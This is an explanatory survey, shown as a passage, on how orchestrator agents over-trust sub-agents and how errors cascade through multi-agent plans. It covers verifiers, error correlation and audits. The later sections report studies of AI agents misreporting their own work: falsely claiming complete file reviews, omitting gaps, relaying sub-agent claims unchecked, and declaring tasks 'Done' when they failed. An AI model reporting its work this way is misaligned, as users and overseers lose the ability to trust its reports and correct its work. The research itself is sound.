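# Unchecked delegation and over-trust of sub-agents in multi-agent planning systems

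## How agents delegate, and when trust in a sub-agent is misplaced

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a calculator, reads the result and then chooses again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop and excludes fixed sequences of language-model calls. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, returns the outcomes to the model, passes messages between agents and sets each agent's permissions.

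A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect what the others do or know. Many such systems are hierarchies. One agent, the orchestrator (also called the lead, main or parent agent), plans the task, gives each sub-agent one part of it and combines the results they report back. Some designs add a verifier, which accepts or rejects a result before another agent uses it. A verifier can be another agent, an ordinary program or a set of tests.

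These teams vary widely in size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A grader checked every proof that a helper submitted, so the lead never had to rely on a helper's claim that a proof was sound. Few tasks have such an exact grader. Ordinary business use is also more modest. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

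### One cycle of delegation

Suppose a researcher in Boston asks an assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The conference runs from Wednesday 10 to Friday 12 March, the researcher flies home on Saturday 13 March, and flights and hotel together may cost at most $1,400. The assistant is an orchestrator with four sub-agents, one each for visa rules, flights, the hotel and the budget.

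The orchestrator first splits the request into parts and works out which ones depend on others. The visa and flight agents can start at once. The hotel agent needs an arrival date, and the budget agent needs both prices. Orchestrators sometimes split work badly. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that early versions of Anthropic's 2025 research system started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The company's current guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still includes advice for sessions that start more sub-agents than the task needs.

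Next, the orchestrator chooses a sub-agent for each part. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the model matches the task against a short written description of what each sub-agent is for (Anthropic, *Subagents in the SDK*). The description need not include how often the sub-agent gets things right. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists agents' difficulty in assessing each other's competence as one of the structural causes of failure.

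The parent agent then writes a brief, which usually has to include everything the sub-agent needs from it. In Anthropic's toolkit, a sub-agent normally starts a fresh conversation and receives only the brief from its parent, so any file path, error message or earlier decision it needs must be in the brief. (The exception is a "fork", which copies the parent's conversation.) The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in work tasks, also require every brief to be self-contained. Anthropic's 2025 system needed briefs with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the lead agent wrote just a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

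In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns physics mathematics into checkable proofs, the orchestrator can add to its instructions a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. But most briefs are free prose. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a framework for personal assistants, warns that such briefs have no fixed format for software to check, so the task is specified correctly only if the orchestrator happens to word it correctly. In the Lisbon case, the orchestrator asks the flight agent for an airline, a price and an arrival date. If it had also asked for departure and arrival times, it could have compared the date with them.

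The flight agent now works in its own loop. It searches, opens airline pages and picks a flight that leaves Boston on the evening of Monday 8 March and lands on the morning of Tuesday 9 March. In most designs the orchestrator cannot step in at this stage. Anthropic's 2025 lead agent waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them while they ran. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a design in which a sub-agent can pause halfway and return control to the orchestrator, which then revises the brief or replaces the sub-agent.

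The flight agent reports an arrival on Monday 8 March and a price of $700, but it has copied the departure date into the arrival field. The airline page with the right date is in the flight agent's context, which the orchestrator never sees. These systems are designed to work this way. In Anthropic's toolkit, only the sub-agent's final message returns to the parent, without the tool calls or their results. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long web research, the main agent cannot observe a sub-agent's intermediate steps. In *Hermes* (2026), where agents solve hard problems through rounds of delegation, the delegating agent sees only reports, and the sub-agent never sees the original problem. A developer can keep the full trace of the run, but the orchestrator does not have it when making decisions.

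During integration, the orchestrator passes the date 8 March to the hotel agent, which reserves five nights at $150. The budget agent adds up the prices it receives.

| Sub-agent | What it worked from | What it reported | Correct result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Visa | Entry rules | No visa needed | No visa needed |
| Flights | Airline pages | Arrives Monday 8 March, $700 | Arrives Tuesday 9 March, $700 |
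| Hotel | Arrival on 8 March | Five nights, $750 | Four nights, $600 |
| Budget | $700 and $750 | $1,450, over the limit | $1,300, within the limit |

Finally, the orchestrator decides whether the job is done or the plan needs another round. Here it reads that the trip is $50 over the limit and asks the hotel agent for a cheaper room, farther from the venue. The replanning step works as designed, but it responds to a budget problem that does not exist. The traveller may also land on Tuesday to find that the hotel has released the room after a no-show on Monday.

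*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of orchestrators, gives credit to a main agent that compares its helpers' outputs "rather than trusting one blindly", and *SearchSwarm* has the main agent judge consistency because no other agent sees all the sub-tasks. Comparison helps when the reports are independent. In the Lisbon case, it would have shown no inconsistency among the flight, hotel and budget reports, because two of them were based on the third.

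### Why systems delegate at all

Agents delegate mainly to save space in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The quality of a model's answers can fall as the window fills. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a fault. The full order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A sub-agent can read that history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

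This saving also creates the checking problem. An orchestrator that reread everything its sub-agents had read would no longer depend on their reports, but it would lose the room it gained by delegating. Any workable check therefore has to take much less effort than the work it checks, as a single look at the airline's timetable would.

Sub-agents can also work at the same time, and each can have its own instructions and tools. Anthropic reports that an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to select the right one. Separate tool sets can also limit damage. For example, a sub-agent that reviews documents can have permission to read files but not to change them.

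Anthropic's 2025 research system remains the best-known example, although its models are now several generations old. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started three to five sub-agents in parallel, each running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal research test, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. For example, the team could identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, and the single agent could not. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Anthropic attributed the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens on the problem, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure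 facts on the web.

The company's advice has since become more cautious. By January 2026 it was warning that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and that context gets lost at each handoff. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reported that across several business deployments, a single agent that loads packaged instructions ("skills") when it needs them frequently beat designs with sub-agents on quality, often at lower cost. The article still recommends sub-agents where a single agent's context measurably overflows, where tasks can run in parallel, or where one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. These are a vendor's observations of its own customers, not results from a controlled trial, but they suggest that designers can avoid some handoffs and the checks those handoffs would need.

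### When reliance exceeds reliability

An orchestrator trusts a sub-agent when it acts on the sub-agent's report. Unchecked delegation, also called blind delegation, means using the result without testing it against anything but that report. The orchestrator in the Lisbon case did this when it passed on the date 8 March, and the delegation would have been unchecked even if the date had been right. Asking the flight agent "are you sure?" would have helped little, since the answer would have been another report from the same source. Opening the booking record would have been an environment check, which tests a report against the world itself.

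Over-trust is relying on another agent more than its reliability or the available evidence warrants. Whether the orchestrator over-trusted the flight agent depends on facts not yet given in the story. If the flight agent gets one date wrong in many thousands and the hotel can be cancelled free of charge, checking every date might well take more effort than it saves, in which case the orchestrator was unlucky. But if the flight agent often confuses the dates of overnight flights, accepting its dates unchecked is over-trust, even on the days when they are correct. A single ruined trip is not enough to tell which case this was. We would also need to know the flight agent's error rate, the evidence the orchestrator had at the time, the effort a check takes, and the harm a mistake does.

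The opposite fault, under-trust, is rejecting or ignoring a correct result. If the flight agent had correctly reported 9 March, an orchestrator that assumed a same-day arrival might have changed the date to 8 March and caused the traveller the same trouble with the hotel. Milder under-trust wastes money, as when an orchestrator repeats a search that a sub-agent has already done well.

In a cascade, other agents accept one agent's error and make further errors because of it. The wrong date led to an unnecessary night, then to a false overspend and then to a worse hotel. Reid and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an invented manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, a second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory and a fourth books the trucks. They argue that the receiving agent typically accepts a flawed input that a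 human colleague might have questioned. The example illustrates how a cascade could happen but is not evidence of how often cascades occur.

How much checking is enough depends on the task as well as the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind published in February, uses the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust placed in an agent to what the agent can really do. It also lists task features that affect oversight, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result, and how hard the result is to verify. A mathematical proof can be checked automatically, so the delegator doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision. By these standards, the orchestrator should check the arrival date before it pays for a non-refundable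 room, but hardly needs to while the itinerary is still a draft.

Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that allocates a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, a clear statement of intent and some means of establishing trust between the parties. They propose this as a standard and say that current systems tend to fall short of it. The flight agent received a task and, through its tools, some authority to act. It is much less clear that it received any responsibility. Its work ended before the traveller left Boston, and it was not held accountable for the date at any later step.

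The hotel agent did exactly what its brief required. Nothing in the brief suggested that the date was wrong, and without the flight details the agent had no easy way to check it. Tomašev and colleagues describe this kind of compliance with a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They warn that the longer the chain of delegation, the further a small misunderstanding can spread. Reid and colleagues describe a related weakness, the "task verification gap", in systems that check each agent's work but never check the final output against what the user asked for. In the Lisbon case, every sub-agent after the first could pass such individual checks. Unless the designer assigns the orchestrator or a verifier to compare the hotel booking with the actual flight, the traveller has to do it.

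## What theory says about unchecked delegation

A single wrong date spoiled the Lisbon plan. How often plans fail this way depends on how many parts they have, how often sub-agents get a part wrong, and how many of those errors a verifier catches.

### How errors add up

Suppose an orchestrator splits a plan into n sub-tasks. Each result is wrong with probability p, a verifier catches a share d of the wrong results, and the system repairs every error it catches. An error then gets through on any one sub-task with probability p(1 − d). The plan succeeds only if no error gets through anywhere. If the errors are independent of each other, this gives:

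Probability that the plan fails = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If each of ten sub-tasks has a 5% error rate, an unchecked plan fails about 40% of the time. A verifier that catches 80% of errors cuts the failure rate to about 10%, while one that catches 30% of errors cuts it only to 30%.

| Sub-tasks (p = 5%) | No verifier | Verifier catches 30% | Verifier catches 80% |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 5% |
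| 10 | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% | 18% |

The formula assumes that any single error makes the whole plan fail, which is not true of many plans. It also assumes that errors are independent, but ten copies of one model may all misread the same ambiguous instruction. When errors coincide like this, plans fail less often overall than the formula predicts (in the extreme case, 5% of the time instead of 40%). But the ten reports would then agree, so an orchestrator that compared them would not detect the error.

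In a chain, each agent builds on the previous agent's result. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyzes this case with a mathematical model and simulations. If an agent introduces an error with probability p and receives a corrupted input with probability m, and a check catches a share d of corrupted inputs, the agent's output is corrupted with probability p + (1 − p)(1 − d)m. With p at 5% and no checks, 40% of outputs are corrupted after ten agents, and the share approaches 100% as the chain grows. With checks that catch 80% of inherited errors, the share levels off at about 6%, because later checks can catch errors that earlier ones miss. Most of that 6% consists of new errors by the latest agent, which a check on its input cannot catch.

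### When the verifier misses the same errors

The catch rate d depends on how far the verifier's mistakes overlap with the sub-agent's. A new random seed changes which words a model picks but not what it learned in training, so agents run with different seeds can still share a misconception. Designers sometimes assume that agents' errors are independent. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, several agents vote on each step, and the design treats their errors as independent because each run uses a different seed. The paper also analyses a relaxed version of this assumption.

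Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the overlap. Suppose two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. If r is the correlation between their errors, then:

Probability that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a sub-agent accepts 5% of false claims and its verifier accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, the verifier would catch 90% of the sub-agent's errors. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers. With that correlation between the sub-agent's and verifier's errors, the verifier would catch only 57%. If a plan had ten sub-tasks and each depended on rejecting one false claim, the plan would fail 19% of the time instead of 5%, even though the verifier's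 overall accuracy is the same.

A model can do even worse when it checks its own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when they came from outside. A 64.5% miss rate corresponds to a d of about 0.36, close to that of the weak verifier in the table.

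Adding more verifiers of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. In Han's model, an answer must pass every check in a series. Half of the answers are wrong at the start, and a single check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks' verdicts, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The errors that survive the first check tend to be hard for this kind of verifier to detect, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. If the verifiers can never detect 10% of errors, no number of checks will raise the detection rate d above 0.9.

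Extra checks can do harm when they also reject correct answers. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check helps. But after enough checks, most of the remaining answers are wrong, because the answers that nearly always pass include more wrong ones than correct ones. Han's results come from theory and simulated data, not from deployed verifiers.

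A common remedy is to use a verifier from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by a model from another family is often more useful than self-checking. Gorbett and colleagues found less benefit. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family).

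Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a model. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw model output, which makes them hard to verify.

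### When a check is worth its cost

Let L be the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss on a sub-task is pL. With one, it is c + p(1 − d)L. The check therefore pays roughly when:

p · d · L > c

Suppose a check costs $5 in computing and delay and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $500. The check is worth its cost whenever the error rate is above 1.25%. If the true rate is 5%, each check prevents $20 of expected loss. But an orchestrator that acts as if the rate were 1% would value the check at $4 and skip it. Over ten such sub-tasks, it would expect the unchecked plan to fail about 10% of the time, rather than the actual 40%. It might never discover this mistake, because it can learn a sub-agent's error rate only by checking some results or hearing about failures afterwards.

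The rule is approximate because L varies. An error costs more if later agents build on it, and less if another error has already ruined the plan. With a weaker verifier, where d is 0.3, the same $5 check prevents only $7.50 of loss. The calculation should also include the cost of under-trust. If the verifier rejects one correct result in five, and each false rejection causes $20 of needless work, the cost of the check rises to $8.80, more than the loss it prevents.

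Anand and Singh derive a similar rule for chains, but multiply the benefit by an extra factor of 1 − p, because catching an inherited error achieves nothing if the receiving agent then makes a new one. Their model also includes a test that uses few resources but can degrade without anyone noticing, for example because the test and the work rely on the same faulty tool. As evidence of such a fault builds up, the best policy can switch to a more robust test that uses more resources, or to no check at all if the robust test would use more resources than it saves.

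### The limit on what delegation can add

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, ask how well any arrangement of agents can do with a given amount of information. They model the system as a network without loops. Agents receive signals from outside, such as the user's request, retrieved documents and tool outputs. They pass messages to each other, and the last agent chooses an action. The benchmark is an ideal Bayesian decision maker: a single reasoner that has all the same outside signals, weighs them by the rules of probability and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If S stands for all the outside signals and V(S) for the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve with them, the theorem is:

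Expected loss of the delegated network ≥ V(S)

The agents' actions depend on the correct answer only through the outside signals, because any random choices they make carry no information about it. A single ideal reasoner with the same signals could simulate the whole network and copy its action, so it can always do at least as well as the network. A critic or reviewer that reads only what the other agents have already read therefore adds no evidence.

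Delegation can also lose information, because messages are usually shorter than the evidence behind them. Let B be the shared evidence, M the message that reaches the final agent and Y the correct answer. Suppose the final agent gives a probability for each possible answer and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. For an ideal reasoner, the cost of having only the message is then:

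V(M) − V(B) = I(Y; B | M)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the original evidence would still reveal about the correct answer to someone who already has the message. A very short message can have no loss if it keeps everything relevant. In a chain of handoffs, the losses add up and none can be negative, so no later agent can recover the missing information from the message alone.

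In the Lisbon case, suppose the flight is equally likely to land on either of two dates, the airline page shows the correct one, and the flight agent copies it correctly 95% of the time. The orchestrator initially lacks one bit of information about the date. The flight agent's report supplies about 0.71 bits, and the airline page would supply the remaining 0.29.

Ao and colleagues illustrate the loss with a relay of agents running GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model. A single agent answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, while a relay of three agents answered 43.5% correctly. The handoff was unusually harsh because the first agent was told not to answer and the later ones never saw the question, so the result doesn't measure how much ordinary delegation loses. The format of the message also mattered. On a subset of 50 questions, a three-agent relay scored 58.1% when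 it passed on prose and 75.2% when it passed on a probability for each option.

Other work derives the same limit from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use it to argue that a single agent with the full context can do at least as well as a team that works from messages based on that context. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies it to debates among copies of one model, where further rounds cannot add information about the evidence unless an agent goes back to it.

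These results do not show that a single agent is always better in practice. *PACE* (2026) points out that Tran and Kiela's comparison holds the total amount of reasoning fixed and assumes the single agent reasons just as well when its context is long. Teams can get around the limit when a task needs separate contexts or parallel tools. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the sub-agents read far more than the lead agent could have held in one context window. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that the ranking reversed in Tran and Kiela's experiments when they heavily corrupted the context.

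### What changes when the reasoner is not ideal

Ao and colleagues conclude that a critic that only rereads the final message cannot improve on what an ideal reasoner would already do with that message, but an executable test or an outside validator can. Rereading may still help a language model, which, unlike an ideal reasoner, can miss a contradiction on the first reading and notice it on the second. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors without any outside evidence. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), however, self-correction without outside help can fail to improve reasoning or make it worse, while methods that supply feedback or pose independent questions do better.

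An environment check can help even an ideal reasoner, as long as it adds new information. Ao and colleagues asked the same small model questions about 200 fictional entities. It was right 24.3% of the time without a lookup tool, about the same as guessing, and 82.7% of the time with one. But access to Wikipedia did not raise its score on the general-knowledge questions, probably because the model already knew most of what it could find there.

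Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, directly compared the effect of giving a verifier new evidence with the effect of using a different model. Small open models proposed operations such as restarting a failed job or changing a database, and two verifier calls had to approve each proposal. The first call always used the same model and a data source that could share the proposer's outdated information. The second used either the same model or a different one, and either the same source or an independent copy of the data. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both calls approved.

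| Second verifier call | Same data source | Independent data source |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source therefore helped far more than changing the model (40.9 percentage points against 11.3), as the theorem suggests. The advantage shrank when every source was out of date and disappeared in a test on financial questions, where one verifier rejected every answer and the other did slightly worse with the correct data than with the corrupted data. A new signal helps little if the verifier cannot interpret it. Agents also may not act on better evidence. When Zheng and colleagues gave the independent data to the agents behind 192 unsafe proposals and let them try again, 69.8% of the revised proposals were still unsafe.

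### Why agents might accept results unchecked

The theory shows when a check would be worthwhile, but not why agents skip worthwhile checks. The following explanations are hypotheses, and more than one may be true. Distinguishing them matters because each implies a different remedy.

The simplest explanation for unchecked delegation is that a check immediately uses the orchestrator's tokens, time and context space, while the loss from an error often comes later and falls on the user. If this is the main reason, reducing the resources needed for each check should lead to more checking.

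The orchestrator may also be unable to inspect the result, because it usually receives only a final report, and a wrong report can look just like a correct one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the term "semantic silent failures" for outputs that have the right format and appear successful but are outdated, unsupported or wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a faulty tool returned an error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a believable but wrong value. If the inability to inspect results is the main problem, orchestrators should catch more errors once they can open the underlying sources.

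Training might encourage over-trust. Developers train models to call tools and act on the results, and many harnesses present a sub-agent to the orchestrator as one more tool. The sub-agent's report then arrives in the same form as a calculator's answer, though the report is much less reliable. Reid and colleagues describe a related mechanism in which models trained to be agreeable towards users can become conformist when they work with each other. Neither point proves that training on tool use causes unchecked delegation. A direct test would give a model the same wrong claim once as a tool result and once as another agent's opinion, and compare how often the model checked the claim.

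An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its sub-agents might share their blind spots. It could then read a report carefully and still accept an error because it would have made the same one. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In such cases, an orchestrator would gain little from being told to be more careful and would need outside evidence or a verifier with different weaknesses.

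An orchestrator might also trust an agent on one kind of task because it did well on another. Reid and colleagues call agents' abilities "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. Suppose the flight agent gets 0.5% of prices and 5% of overnight arrival dates wrong, and nine in ten of its tasks involve prices while the rest involve overnight dates. Its average error rate is 0.95%. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 1.25%, so an orchestrator that relied on the average would check nothing, although it should check every overnight date. Keeping separate error records for each kind of task would solve this problem, but it would not help with shared blind spots.

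Finally, the cause may lie in the harness. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that orchestration software for coding agents implements "coordination contracts", not "verification contracts". The software confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared the task finished, but not that the output is correct. If the orchestrator or the people in charge treat "finished" as "correct", no one checks the output. Assigning a verifier does not necessarily solve this problem. In a run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator sent a sub-agent's code to a second agent for checking, then accepted the second agent's safety claim even though the run's record contradicted it.

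## Audits of agents' work and of what they report about it

An orchestrator cannot work out a sub-agent's error rate from reports alone. Researchers can estimate it better by comparing an agent's report with the trace of its run or by inspecting the files it returns. The agents in the audits described here reported to people or test harnesses, not to an orchestrator, so applying the measured rates to sub-agents is an inference.

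### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents large sets of files to review and then checked which files the agents had read. The five tasks were a security audit of a billing service, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and the use of 519 documents to plan a software team's next work period. Each set contained one to four planted defects, such as full card numbers in a database or a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

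Eight proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The largest set of files fitted in every proprietary model's context window, so those models did not have to skip anything for lack of space.

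A file counted as read if even one line found in no other file in the set appeared in the tool results of the agent or its sub-agents. Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

A recipient can still use an incomplete review if the agent admits that it is incomplete. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap. But agents admitted such gaps in only 19.6% of the incomplete runs, and their reports were misleading in the other 80.4%.

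Most of the misleading reports contained a false claim of completeness (52.8% of incomplete runs). Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In the rest (27.5% of incomplete runs), the agent made no such claim but did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked how it scoped its review. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not put its contents in the model's context.

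The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The misleading reports also took different forms. When Opus 5 left a gap, its report always either admitted the gap or claimed that it had read everything. Grok 4.6's reports did not mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete runs and made a false claim in 10%.

A verifier needs different methods to catch false claims and omissions. A program can test the claim "I read all 240 files" against the log of tool calls. But if a report doesn't mention a gap in the work, it may contain no false sentence to test, so the verifier has to start from the brief, list what the agent should have covered, and look for what is missing.

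The parts that agents skipped often contained real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), probably in part because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Admitting a gap therefore doesn't indicate better work, but it does let the recipient know which parts still need review.

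Agents failed to report 17% of the defects for which all the evidence had appeared in their tool results. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to check, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. Even a careful orchestrator would find no error if it received only the restatement.

### When the reviewer delegates

Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times on the same tasks. They forbade sub-agents in half of these runs and required them in the other half.

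| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the reviews and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when a delegated review did have a gap, the lead agent hardly ever disclosed it. One possible reason is that a sub-agent had skipped a file without telling the lead agent. The researchers pooled what all the agents had read and judged only the final report, so their results cannot distinguish a lead agent that passed on a sub-agent's false claim from one that misdescribed what it had in its own context. They do quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay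 claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

In one of the better runs, a release check, Claude Fable 5 divided the 221 files among six sub-agents and, by its own account, rechecked every serious finding against the source code. The trace showed that the agents had read every line, and the report included all four defects.

These rates come from demanding tasks and probably overstate the problem in easier ones. The researchers refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A language model also classified each incomplete report as an admission, a silence or a false claim. It reached the same verdict all eight times in 91% of cases, but this consistency does not show that the verdicts were correct. Newer models may be more candid. Anthropic reports that Mythos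 5.1 is less likely than its previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete because graders often cannot tell finished work from a convincing summary. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its older o3 model, and responded by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet their reports were misleading in 94% of incomplete runs. If the explanation is correct, a confident report is weak evidence that an agent did the work.

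### False claims in real coding sessions

Staged reviews cannot measure how often agents misreport ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Developers visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work in 16,118 episodes, 22.6% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. That share grew over time, even though such episodes became less common overall. The figure is a share of developers' complaints, so it leaves out any false claims they did not notice.

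Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, estimated the share of work reports that are unfaithful. They randomly selected sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers working in public code repositories chose to share. They took 435 work reports from these sessions and compared the claims in each with the agent's earlier messages and tool results. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted that record or went beyond what it supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

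Yang and colleagues studied what the false claims were about. They started with cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded, and were able to classify 339 claims. A few claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | "Done", after the agent sent its work to the wrong repository |
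| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | 14 items on a to-do list that held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | A suspected cause of silent audio, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | A health check on the old version of a service, credited to the new one |

Users had noticed all of these errors and agents had conceded them, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody caught.

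In the "Done" case, the user wanted the agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result. But the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy of the repository, which the agent had not updated. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts. An orchestrator that reran the 225 tests would have missed the problem, because the tests did pass. It would have had to open the pull request to see the conflicts.

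In the silent-audio case, an assessment that the agent had delegated suggested, with suitable caution, that one component might not be receiving sound. The agent dropped that caution in its final report and stated that the component carried no audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare them with the trace. In a test on 2,356 claims from the randomly sampled reports, it caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was given the trace and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. If these catch rates carried over to a plan with ten sub-tasks and a 5% error rate on each, the plan would fail about 18% of the time with the simple request and 6% with FaithDetector.

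FaithDetector needs the trace, so the harness would have to run the check or pass the trace to the orchestrator. The result may also slightly overstate the detector's performance, because the human annotators and the detector could share some misjudgements. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of the true claims, a mild form of under-trust. In one case, an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, as such installations normally do. The detector rejected the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

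### Damage that no report mentions

An agent can also return damaged work without making any false claim about it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage in edited documents. To judge an edit, a researcher normally needs a correct version to compare it with. The three Microsoft researchers avoided this by using only edits that a model can reverse. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, and then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If s is the original document and M is the model, the test works as follows:

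Edited document: t = M(s, edit)

Restored document: ŝ = M(t, reverse edit)

Score = similarity between s and ŝ

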